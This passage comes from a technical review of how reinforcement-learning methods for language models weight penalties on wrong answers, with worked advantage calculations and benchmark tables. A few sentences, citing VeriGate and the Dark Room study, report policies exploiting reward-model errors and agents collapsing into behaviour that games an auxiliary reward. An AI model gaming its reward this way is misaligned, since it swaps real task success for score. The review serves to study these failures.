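| Qwen2.5 3B, MATH | 33.9% | not tested | 36.3% |

These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. NTHR did better each time, but they give small tests the same weight as large ones, which weakens the evidence. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 12.5 points on a small set of AMC contest problems, but its scores fell on MATH-500 and on the olympiad problems.

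Removing all the penalties usually made the sampled right answers much more likely, but it lowered the only average score on which Deng and colleagues tested it. A rise in the probability of known solutions is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do on new problems.

Similar problems arise when models use tools. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that search for information over several steps. It concludes that wrong responses harm right ones most when the model assigns the wrong ones a low probability or when the two are closely similar. Grading each step separately would directly address the blame that correct steps share with mistaken ones, but it requires a grader that can find the mistake.

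### Clipping

The most common safeguard against runaway updates comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm on which GRPO builds. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. For an advantage A, PPO maximises

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

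| Ratio ρ | Token with positive advantage | Token with negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Pushed up | No push |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Pushed up | Pushed down |
| Above 1.2 | No push | Pushed down, more strongly as ρ grows |

Clipping limits how far a penalty can lower a token's probability in one batch. In the next batch, the limit is relative to the new probability, so another penalty can lower it further, but only if the model samples the token again.

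PPO's rule treats rewarded and penalised tokens differently when the model has moved in the wrong direction. If a penalised token's probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.3, the ratio is 3 and the penalty has three times its usual weight. PPO sets no upper limit on this weight. A stronger correction makes sense because the token has become more likely despite appearing in a wrong response, but a few very large ratios can dominate an update.

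Clipping keeps training on old data stable by ignoring much of that data. In Le Roux and colleagues' experiment, PPO made little progress because most responses soon fell outside the permitted range. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, concluded that GRPO's stability depends much more on clipping than on weighting the updates by ρ. They also found that widening the range far beyond the usual limits can often speed up training without making it unstable.

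The two limits can be different distances from 1. In Xi and colleagues' tests, raising the upper limit improved performance and slowed the loss of entropy, because the model could learn more from unlikely tokens in right responses. Lowering the lower limit let through more penalties on unlikely tokens, so performance fell and entropy collapsed faster, as expected from the squeezing effect.

BAPO, a method from Xi and colleagues, resets both limits at each update. They found that wrong responses dominated training, partly because models write longer responses to hard questions, so failures contain more tokens. BAPO starts with a range of 0.6 to 1.2 and raises both limits in small steps until right responses supply at least 40% of the learning signal. The lower limit can rise to 0.9, which stops a penalty once the probability has fallen by 10%, and the upper limit can rise to 3.

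| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GRPO | 69.2% | 59.2% |
| 7B | BAPO | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| 32B | GRPO | 84.6% | 78.8% |
| 32B | BAPO | 87.1% | 80.0% |

Each test has only 30 problems, so even the largest gain in the table amounts to one problem, though the scores average 16 attempts. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved more clearly on the MATH benchmark, from 58.4% to 66.0%.

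### Lowering the baseline

Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE), which Arnal and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2025, subtracts a baseline slightly below the group's average reward. In a group with two right responses out of eight, the average is 0.25, so the usual advantages before any rescaling are +0.75 for right responses and −0.25 for wrong ones. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 changes them to +0.85 and −0.15.

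Every response's advantage has risen by 0.1, whether the response is right or wrong. Yao and colleagues showed that this change is equivalent to adding a second loss to ordinary REINFORCE. This loss trains the model to imitate all the responses in the data. It is the last part of Le Roux and colleagues' decomposition, and it keeps the model close to the policy that generated the responses. As a side effect, when every response in a group is wrong, each has an advantage of +0.1, so the model learns to imitate its wrong answers.

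*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to accept this. A model trained on a fixed set of responses may overestimate responses that the data hardly cover, and the lowered baseline makes it more cautious about them. Combined with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, the lowered baseline provably lets the model do about as well as any policy that the data cover well. Without it, the guarantee requires data that cover every policy the model might adopt.

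In practice, AsymRE has had mixed results. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared it with GRPO, training both on old responses. AsymRE averaged 48.4% over seven mathematics benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 46.4%. But AsymRE scored lower than GRPO on the AMC problems and on both years of AIME, with 14.2% against GRPO's 18.5% on AIME 2025.

### Fading out old penalties

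Le Roux and colleagues' own method, tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR), reduces a penalty as the model becomes less likely to repeat the mistake. A right response has a weight of 1, as in likelihood training. A wrong response has a weight of

min( π(y)/μ(y), 1 )

If the overdose had a probability of 0.2 in the old model and now has 0.02, its penalty has a tenth of the original weight. The average push on its logit is then −0.02 instead of −0.20, the same as with fresh responses. Le Roux and colleagues proved that this weighting removes the unlimited gain from lowering log-probabilities. The gain would remain unlimited unless the weight on negatively rewarded responses could fall to zero.

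Llama 3 8B improved steadily when trained with TOPR on the same GSM8K solutions on which uncorrected REINFORCE had collapsed. It ended well ahead of models trained with DPO, with PPO or on right solutions alone. TOPR also sharply reduced the share of outputs without a final answer. Wrong responses were useful in large numbers once their penalties were tapered. Accuracy was highest when right responses made up 10% to 20% of the effective training data, and it fell markedly when they made up more than half.

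The upper limit of 1 on the weight also matters. In a harsher test, with 60% wrong responses and a looser limit on step size, TOPR still improved the model, but using the ratio π/μ without any limits left the model worse than before training.

Long responses may be a problem for TOPR, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1% less likely, the product is 0.007, so a small change in the model nearly removes the penalty. Le Roux and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens, whereas reasoning models can write tens of thousands.

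The method also requires the old model's probabilities, which are awkward to track when separate machines write the responses. *ASymPO* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods meant to work without them. The simpler one multiplies all negative advantages by 0.2. The other, also called ASymPO, divides each response's advantage by the average negative log-probability of its tokens under the current model. If a wrong response's tokens now have a typical probability of 0.05, its penalty is divided by 3.0. If a right response's tokens have a typical probability of 0.8, its advantage is divided by 0.22, which makes it 4.5 times as large.

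| Model | No correction | GRPO with clipping | Penalties × 0.2 | ASymPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | collapsed | 37.5% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | collapsed | 30.8% | 29.6% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | collapsed | 45.5% | 45.5% | 45.1% |

The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. Both methods prevented the collapse, which supports the diagnosis that old wrong responses caused it. However, neither method consistently beat ordinary clipping.

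A developer can also mask old failures, leaving them out of the update. PPO clipping already does this for single tokens whose probability has fallen far enough. But masking every wrong response goes too far. Liu and colleagues report that reducing the weight on penalties from 0.2 to zero gave weak results, because nothing then explicitly discouraged the model's bad responses.

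## What experiments show about learning from wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues did the opposite of masking by excluding right answers from the update and training only on wrong ones. The model became almost as accurate as one trained with GRPO, and it kept a wider range of solutions. Some other researchers found that training on right answers alone works nearly as well, while others found that putting extra weight on penalties makes a model's solutions less varied. These studies used different metrics, starting models and training lengths, which may account for much of the disagreement.

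### Pass@k

A model's accuracy on a single attempt is its pass@1. If it solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem, meaning the chance that at least one of k responses is right, is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 and pass@8 can rank models differently. A model that always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@8 of 50%. A model that solves every problem 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@8 of 94%. The first model is better for a clinician who reads one answer, but the second is better if a program can check the responses and pick out a right one. The second model also has more to gain from further reinforcement learning, because training can only reward right answers that the model sometimes produces.

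Making only k attempts at each problem gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore sample a larger number of responses, n, count the right ones, c, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen responses are wrong. If 2 responses out of 10 are right, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k when k is large. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time.

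### Training on right or wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from the MATH benchmark, with eight responses per problem and rewards of +1 and −1. One run used only the right responses and another only the wrong ones, both without a baseline. GRPO and PPO used both kinds. The researchers then sampled 256 responses to each test problem.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
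|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training only with penalties for wrong answers raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, although no update directly reinforced a right answer. Training only on right answers did nearly as well on the first attempt, but the resulting model did worse than the untrained one when given four or more attempts per problem. The entropy of the model trained on right answers dropped quickly, while the model trained on wrong answers stayed close to its original entropy. The AIME results are weaker evidence, because a difference of 3.3 points at pass@256 is a single problem.

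The last row of the table is a method that Zhu and colleagues call Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives a reward of 0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Apart from a change of scale, this is the same as rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline of 0.91. Its good results therefore fit what Chung and colleagues saw in bandits, where high baselines kept the learner's choices varied for longer.

Zhu and colleagues trained and tested the second model, Qwen3-4B, with its "thinking mode", in which it reasons at length before answering, turned off. Trained on wrong answers only, it scored 94.0% at pass@1 and 98.0% at pass@64 on MATH, compared with 93.9% and 98.2% with GRPO. But before this training, the model already scored 94.5% and 97.8% in thinking mode, so the penalties may have brought out an ability it already had. Training on right answers only did not bring out that ability, and it lowered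 pass@k on MATH. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it reinforced the model's usual way of answering rather than better ones.

If each update used fresh responses, the two one-sided runs should behave alike on average, because their advantages differ only by a constant. But Zhu and colleagues took several steps on each batch and clipped the updates. The runs also learned from different numbers of responses, because a model gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones as it improves.

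Training with penalties alone worked at first, but performance declined noticeably over hundreds of steps. Weighted-REINFORCE, which also gives a small reward for right answers, did not have this problem, so that reward may be enough to keep training stable.

### Right answers alone as a competitor to GRPO

Xiong and colleagues found more support for training on right answers. They compared GRPO with RAFT, which in their experiments trains on every right response, and with RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT. The scores below are averages over three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem.

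| Training | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

On the Qwen model, GRPO, which also trains on wrong answers, scored only 0.2 points higher than RAFT++. RAFT++ learned faster for roughly the first 100 iterations, but then its entropy levelled off at a low value, its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 kept entropy higher and improved the later stages of training on Llama. Penalties therefore help partly by keeping the model's responses varied, which other methods can also do.

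These results conflict less with those of Zhu and colleagues than they appear to. Xiong and colleagues averaged over 16 separate attempts, which estimates pass@1, and Zhu and colleagues found little difference on pass@1 too. Zhu and colleagues' model trained on right answers scored 2.2 points below GRPO on MATH and 1.3 points above it on AIME. The large gap appeared only at high k, which Xiong and colleagues did not report.

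### The strength of the starting model

A penalty only rules out a wrong answer, so it helps only if the right answer is already among the model's likely alternatives. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGPO* that training on wrong answers alone therefore suits strong models and fails when a model is weak or the range of possible answers is vast. Their method compares responses within a group, as GRPO does, and subtracts a further 1 from the advantage of every wrong response. Right responses get a larger advantage when they are rare in their group and none when every response is right. They report gains in both accuracy and pass@k on five mathematics benchmarks.

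Xiong and colleagues' table gives this explanation some support. REINFORCE, which penalises every wrong answer at full strength, scored 2.2 points lower than RAFT++ on the Qwen model and 3.4 points lower on the weaker Llama model. But much of the gap may have come from penalising groups in which every answer was wrong.

Zhu and colleagues added Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in the NeurIPS version of their study. They report that training on wrong answers alone improved performance over the starting models for values of k up to 256, so the effect is probably not limited to Qwen models. This does not show that the method works for weak models, since a Llama 3.1 8B model solved 54% of MATH problems after GRPO training in Feng and colleagues' experiment. A better test would train one model with penalties alone on separate sets of problems that it solves 1%, 10% and 50% of the time.

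### Positive and negative mass

Meta's *Don't Let Gains FADE*, which Decugis and colleagues revised in December 2026, separates two choices that most methods mix together: how strongly to weight penalties against rewards, and which prompts to emphasise. For a prompt with solve rate p, let w₊ be the weight on each right response and w₋ the weight on each wrong one. The update is then

p · w₊ · s₊ − (1 − p) · w₋ · s₋

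where s₊ and s₋ are again the average gradients for right and wrong responses. Decugis and colleagues call p · w₊ the positive mass and (1 − p) · w₋ the negative mass. The table works out both for some of the methods they compare, on a hard prompt and an easy one.

| Method | Positive mass | Negative mass | Masses at p = 0.2 | Masses at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | p | 0 | 0.20 and 0 | 0.80 and 0 |
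| Wrong answers only | 0 | 1 − p | 0 and 0.80 | 0 and 0.20 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 0.1p | 1 − p | 0.02 and 0.80 | 0.08 and 0.20 |
| Dr. GRPO | p(1 − p) | p(1 − p) | 0.16 and 0.16 | 0.16 and 0.16 |
| GRPO | √(p(1 − p)) | √(p(1 − p)) | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.40 |
| MaxRL | 1 − p | 1 − p | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.20 and 0.20 |
| Pass@8 reward | p(1 − p)⁷ | 0 | 0.04 and 0 | almost 0 and 0 |

MaxRL divides the usual advantage by the solve rate, which favours hard prompts. The pass@8 reward counts a right response only if the other seven in its group are wrong. Comparing the pass@8 reward directly with GRPO would show little about the effect of penalties, because the reward removes them and also changes how much weight hard prompts get.

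Decugis and colleagues varied only the balance between positive and negative advantages in Dr. GRPO, by dividing every negative advantage by a number δ. The positive mass is then δ times the negative mass on every prompt. A δ of 0.5 doubles the penalties, and a very large δ removes them. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they first fine-tuned on worked solutions and then trained with reinforcement learning on competitive programming problems.

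With δ above 1, entropy collapsed, as Zhu and Xiong had also found. With δ below 1, entropy rose, but the solutions did not become more varied. On two versions of a programming test and two years of AIME, the model with δ = 0.5 scored 1.0 to 2.3 points lower than the balanced model at pass@100, but it scored higher at pass@1 on three of the four.

That is nearly the reverse of the pattern Zhu and colleagues found, and the length of training may explain the difference. Decugis and colleagues evaluated the δ = 0.5 model after 40,000 steps on one of the programming tests, while Zhu and colleagues saw the results of training on wrong answers alone decline after hundreds of steps. Entropy is also a poor substitute for measuring pass@k. In the Meta study, methods with higher entropy tended to have less varied solutions.

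The weight given to each prompt also affects pass@k. Dr. GRPO gives most weight to prompts that the model solves half the time, so harder prompts improve more slowly. Decugis and colleagues fitted the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts to a curve proportional to k^(−b), where a larger b means that extra attempts help more. On a test of repairing real software, Dr. GRPO lowered b from 0.39 to 0.34, while a variant that gives harder prompts more weight kept it at 0.39. Both methods have equal positive and negative mass, so the balance between rewards and penalties cannot explain the difference.

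### How Adam raises tokens that the model never sampled

With fresh responses, the probability-weighted gradients of right and wrong responses cancel: p · s₊ = −(1 − p) · s₋. The average update therefore becomes

(w₊ + w₋) · ∇p

where ∇p is the direction that raises the solve rate. Changing the balance should alter the size of this update but not its direction. Decugis and colleagues trace the change in entropy to Adam, the type of optimizer they used to turn gradients into parameter changes. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by its typical recent size. A tiny gradient that always points the same way can then move a parameter about as far as a large one.

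If a token appears in none of a prompt's eight responses, each right response lowers its logit slightly and each wrong response raises it slightly, in proportion to the token's probability. When two responses are right, Dr. GRPO gives each of them an advantage of 0.75 and each of the six wrong ones −0.25, so the advantages sum to zero. With δ = 0.5, each wrong response gets −0.5 and the sum is −1.5, so the unsampled token's logit is pushed up overall.

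In plain gradient descent this hardly matters, because a token with a probability of one in a million gets an update of about that size. Adam removes the dependence on probability, so every unsampled token rises by about the same amount, including tokens that make no sense in the context. Qwen's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, and most never appear in a given batch. If right answers dominate the advantages instead, Adam lowers all those tokens together and entropy falls.

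Decugis and colleagues looked for signs of this in the weights. In runs with unbalanced advantages, the largest component of the change in the model's output layer had the same sign for more than 99.9% of tokens. These included Chinese, Russian, Thai and Arabic tokens, although the training problems were about programming. With δ = 0.3, about 97% of the total change in weights was in the output layer, compared with less than 10% for Dr. GRPO.

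The sign pattern alone does not show whether the tokens' probabilities rose or fell, but the rise in entropy fits the prediction. The proof covers a simplified version of Adam that keeps no running averages. In the researchers' simulations, the usual version showed the same effect for tokens that the model samples very rarely.

### Why the smaller model needed stronger penalties

The 7-billion-parameter model did best with a δ of 0.3 to 0.5, which made penalties two to three times their usual strength. A 32-billion-parameter model did best with a δ of 0.8, which made them only a quarter stronger than usual.

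Decugis and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the right solutions. A small model's right solutions rely on a few brittle patterns, so rewarding them narrows the model quickly. They compared the hidden vectors of right and wrong solutions, after removing the main direction they all shared, and found that right solutions were 2.4 to 4.4 times as similar to one another as wrong ones. Penalising the wrong solutions, which are more varied, counteracts the narrowing. If a larger model's right solutions are about as varied as its wrong ones, it needs this correction less.

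Besides size, the two models differed in family, maximum solution length and the group size used in training. This one comparison therefore cannot establish that larger models generally need weaker penalties.

Stronger penalties also distort the output layer most in the smaller model, so a fixed δ is a compromise. Decugis and colleagues propose FADE, which strengthens penalties only when entropy falls below a target, usually about half the starting entropy. It sets δ to 1 plus the current entropy minus the target, and keeps it between 0.3 and 1. If the target is 1.0 and entropy drops to 0.6, δ becomes 0.6 and penalties grow by two thirds. FADE also gives most weight to prompts whose solve rate is near the current average.

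| Training of the 7B model | Programming pass@1 | Programming pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 37.4% | 62.5% |
| Penalties doubled (δ = 0.5) | 35.7% | 60.5% |
| Balanced, with more weight on hard prompts | 40.3% | 66.0% |
| FADE | 40.7% | 68.2% |

The balanced method with more weight on hard prompts achieved most of FADE's improvement over Dr. GRPO without changing the penalties. On the 32-billion-parameter model, FADE scored 1.1 points higher than Dr. GRPO at pass@1, less than the reported standard deviation, and 1.6 points higher at pass@100.

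### Which wrong answers to train on

An earlier study, *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024), found that whether wrong answers help at all can depend on which ones are used. The researchers used GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write new mathematics problems with solutions, then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on them. Training on a model's own correct solutions was as effective as doubling the number of problems, and adding wrong solutions in the right way was as effective as multiplying it by eight.

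Applying DPO to pairs of complete right and complete wrong solutions brought no improvement over fine-tuning. The successful method finds the step where a wrong solution fails. The model writes several continuations after each step, and the share that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success from that point. The method cuts the solution off at the first step where that chance is lowest, then uses DPO to train the model to prefer a right solution over this fragment.

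If a dose calculation contains a misplaced decimal point but the arithmetic after it is correct, the method cuts off the calculation at the mistake. It therefore doesn't penalise the later arithmetic, but it still penalises the correct steps before the mistake.

Wrong solutions also help when right ones contain bad steps that the verifier has missed. Setlur and colleagues deliberately inserted such steps into right solutions written by a fine-tuned model. A model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the fine-tuned model.

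The eightfold figure refers to the number of problems, and accuracy rose much less. In the experiments, the error rate after ordinary fine-tuning fell roughly as D^(−0.15) on grade-school problems and D^(−0.05) on the harder MATH benchmark, where D is the number of problems. Eight times as many problems would cut errors by about 27% on the grade-school problems and 10% on MATH. The method also needs extra computation to generate the continuations.

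Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, selected for plausibility instead. They trained a separate model to write convincing wrong solutions by reversing the usual reward. A properly formatted wrong answer earned 1 plus a bonus for the apparent quality of its reasoning. A right answer earned only a small bonus, and bad formatting earned −1. Without the formatting penalty, the model could have earned its reward by making its answers unreadable. In one example, a grading model scored one of these convincing wrong solutions at 3.34, a correct solution at 3.21 and an ordinary wrong one at −3.13.

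Di and colleagues then took three models already trained with GRPO and trained them further with DPO, using the models' own right answers as the preferred responses and the convincing wrong answers as the rejected ones. Of the ways of using wrong answers that they compared, only this one beat GRPO alone on all three models. The others included DPO with ordinary wrong answers and DPO with wrong answers from a model trained with a different quality check. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average improvement over seven benchmarks was about 2%.

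The result agrees with the Likra experiment, in which a model learned more from plausible wrong answers than from correct ones. It is harder to reconcile with Deng's and Razin's findings that penalties do most damage when a wrong response closely resembles a right one, possibly because Di and colleagues took their wrong solutions from a separate model. These may follow the same reasoning as the right solutions but share less of their wording, so the penalty would fall on fewer tokens that also appear in the right solutions. The models had also already trained on their more obvious mistakes during GRPO, which left the subtle ones to learn from.

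In this method, plausibility depends on the reasoning, not the size of the error. A well-argued solution that ends in 500 mg is therefore a good training example, unlike a garbled one that ends in 55 mg.

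## Rewards that measure how wrong an answer is

A grader can give 55 mg a mild penalty and 500 mg a severe one, but the training algorithm may cancel the difference before it updates the model. GRPO does this whenever a group contains answers with only two different scores.

### Why two outcomes hide the size of a penalty

Suppose that k of the G responses in a group are right and earn 1, while the rest are wrong and earn −c. The mean reward is then [k − c(G − k)]/G. Each right response lies above the mean by (1 + c)(G − k)/G, and each wrong one lies below it by (1 + c)k/G. The standard deviation is (1 + c) · √(k(G − k))/G. GRPO divides the distances from the mean by the standard deviation, so the factor 1 + c cancels and leaves the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0:

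A(right) = √((G − k)/k)  A(wrong) = −√(k/(G − k))

With two right doses and six overdoses, a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 25 both give advantages of +1.73 and −0.58.

*MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that this holds for any two sets of rewards that differ only in scale or by a constant. Multiplying both scores by 13 and subtracting 12 turns a penalty of 1 into a penalty of 25. With two outcomes, the scores can therefore determine which one is better, but not by how much.

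Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, so the factor survives. In the notation of Bay and Yearick, its update is

(1 + c) · [k(G − k)/G²] · (s₊ − s₋)

Raising the penalty from 1 to 25 makes this step 13 times as long but doesn't change its direction. If every prompt has the same penalty, the increase acts like a larger learning rate, and Adam would remove most of its effect. If the penalties differ between prompts, a question with a large penalty, such as one about a dangerous drug, influences the model more than one about a vitamin. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) relies on the same fact, that a multiplier shared by all the responses to a prompt affects the update only without the division.

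The division can also inflate a trivial difference. *ViRA* (2026) shows that if one response in a group of N scores slightly below the others, which all score the same, its advantage is −√(N − 1), however small the gap. For example, if eight answers are all correct but one loses 0.01 for being too long, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as a single overdose would get in a group with seven correct doses.

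### Three outcomes

When a group contains three different scores, rescaling preserves the ratio of the gaps between them, so the size of a penalty starts to matter. The next table shows a group with two right answers worth 1, four near misses worth 0 and two dangerous answers whose score varies.

| Score of a dangerous answer | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a near miss | Advantage of a dangerous answer |
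|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| −5 | +0.85 | +0.43 | −1.71 |
| −25 | +0.64 | +0.55 | −1.73 |

Lowering the score for dangerous answers from −1 to −5 reduces the group's mean from 0 to −1, so the near misses are now above average and GRPO reinforces them. The harsher penalty barely changes the dangerous answers' own advantage, which can never fall below −1.73 in this group, the value it would have if the other six answers all scored the same. At −25, GRPO gives a right answer and a near miss almost the same advantage.

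If the only goal is a higher average score, reinforcing near misses is not a mistake, since replacing an overdose with a near miss raises the average. The effect should also fade, because if dangerous answers score −5, near misses fall below average again once right answers outnumber dangerous ones by more than five to one. By then, however, the model may have settled on near misses, as Chung and colleagues' learners sometimes settled on the second-best arm.

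Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, observed this problem when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare two solutions to a problem and rate each for correctness. The reward was 1 for a clear preference for the right solution, 0.5 for a slight one, −1 for a tie or a slight preference for the wrong one, and −2 for a clear preference for the wrong one. In one group the mean reward was −1.125, so a response with a reward of −1 received an advantage of +0.125. In one early training batch, 18% of the responses were wrong but had positive advantages.

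Their remedy is a floor under the baseline:

b = max(R_min, group mean)

R_min is the lowest reward that counts as correct. Here it is 0, so the response that earned −1 gets an advantage of −1. In the dose example, where dangerous answers earn −5, setting R_min to 0.5 gives advantages of +0.5 for right answers, −0.5 for near misses and −5.5 for dangerous answers, before any rescaling. Training therefore discourages all errors, the worst ones most strongly.

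The floor improved scores on unfamiliar problems but slightly lowered them on familiar ones. After training on programming, the model with the floor averaged 61.7% on mathematics, compared with 60.2% for GRPO, and 65.5% on programming, compared with 67.1%. After training on mathematics, the two models scored almost the same on programming. Garg and colleagues note that the right value for the floor is an open choice, because people need a floor precisely when the reward scale is unreliable.

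Graded rewards can cause the opposite error too, and make a right answer less likely. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDEPO*, trained models to write mathematical proofs that the program Lean can check. Their reward adds three parts of equal weight: +1 or −1 for correctness, and scores between −1 and 1 for brevity and for avoiding repetition. Suppose a group contains three short right proofs with a total of 3, one long and repetitive right proof with a total of −1, and four short wrong proofs with a total of 1. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation 1.32, which gives these advantages:

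| Proof | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right and short (three) | 3 | +1.13 |
| Right but long and repetitive (one) | −1 | −1.89 |
| Wrong but short (four) | 1 | −0.38 |

GRPO pushes the long right proof down five times as hard as each wrong one. *GDEPO* states that this happens only if the right responses score below the group's mean on average. That condition is sufficient, but this example shows it isn't necessary, because the right proofs average 2, well above the mean.

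To prevent this, Yan and colleagues used Lean's verdict to set the sign of the advantage and the other scores to set only its size. They rescaled the style scores within each group to run from 0 to 1. A correct proof with rescaled score S gets S, and an incorrect one gets −(1 − S). They compared three versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, averaging ten training runs for each.

| Reward | MiniF2F (244 problems) | PutnamBench (644 problems) |
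|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 84.8% | 27 solved |
| Three parts added together | 83.2% | 24 solved |
| Sign from Lean, size from style | 85.3% | 31 solved |

Adding the correctness and style rewards together made the proofs shorter, but fewer of them were correct. Using correctness to set the sign of the advantage and style to set its size restored the number of correct proofs and still shortened them somewhat. A designer could replace style with severity, so that every wrong dose gets a negative advantage and an overdose gets the most negative one.

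### Partial credit and step-level rewards

The graded signal that takes the least extra work reuses information that the training run already has. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a failed program partial credit according to its average similarity to the working programs in the same group. The designer sets only the maximum credit. If every program in the group fails, there is nothing to compare them with, so none gets credit.

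However, similarity to a correct answer is a poor measure of harm. A program that computes a tenfold overdose may differ from a correct program by a single character, making it more similar than a harmless program that crashes before giving any dose. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns more generally that partial credit can go to confidently wrong answers.

Step-level rewards are meant to show where a solution failed, which a verifier of final answers cannot do. A process reward model, trained to score individual steps, can show this, but *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained on those scores learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

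Setlur and colleagues estimated the chance of success after each step from the policy's own continuations, so they needed no separate scoring model. This sets the size of each penalty automatically, and a mistake that ruins the solution is penalised more than one the model usually corrects. The method takes a lot of compute, since ten steps with four continuations each require 40 extra partial solutions. It also measures only the chance of a right answer, so a step that leads to 55 mg and one that leads to 500 mg get the same penalty if both rule out the correct dose of 50 mg.

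Small rewards at every step can dominate training when GRPO rescales them. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents built on language models received an extra reward at each step for accurate predictions, multiplied by a small coefficient to keep it minor. Early in training, whole groups of attempts failed at the task, so their rewards differed only in the prediction reward and an equally small penalty for invalid actions. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancelled the small coefficient and produced advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction. The agents collapsed into behaviour that suited the prediction reward. Agents trained with the same rescaling and the same penalty, but without the prediction reward, never collapsed.

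### Rubrics with negative points

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each worth some number of points. A language model judges which criteria a response meets. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test models on 5,000 health conversations, uses rubrics that doctors wrote. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a response's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the rubric's total positive points.

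*OPD Before RL* (2026), which trains models on rubric rewards, lists some of the criteria for a question about neck pain from looking at a phone. An answer earns 9 points for direct instructions on relieving the strain and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 for not warning the user to seek professional help if symptoms such as numbness develop. On these three criteria alone, an answer with both pieces of advice but no warning scores (9 + 6 − 5)/15 = 0.67, and an answer with none of the three scores −0.33.

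*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) keeps negative scores for single conversations and limits only the overall average to the range from 0 to 1. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* limits each score to that range. If a training reward does the same, a useless answer and a harmful one can both earn 0, so training does not penalise the harmful one more.

Without such a limit, it makes no difference whether a rubric subtracts points for a fault or awards them for its absence. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) phrases its "pitfall" criteria positively, for example as "avoids misinformation", so a response with the fault fails to earn 0.9 points instead of losing them. The two scores differ by a constant for each prompt, which GRPO removes.

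In that work, language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer and labelled each one by importance. The researchers set the scale by hand, with 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. With 16 responses per prompt and 20 criteria, judging each criterion separately requires 320 verdicts per prompt. It takes less computation to have the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall rating. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 35.9% on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, compared with 23.9% when the judge rated answers without a rubric and 31.7% when it had only a reference answer. Leaving out the pitfalls made little difference, perhaps because the models that wrote the rubrics did not predict the mistakes that the trained model would make.

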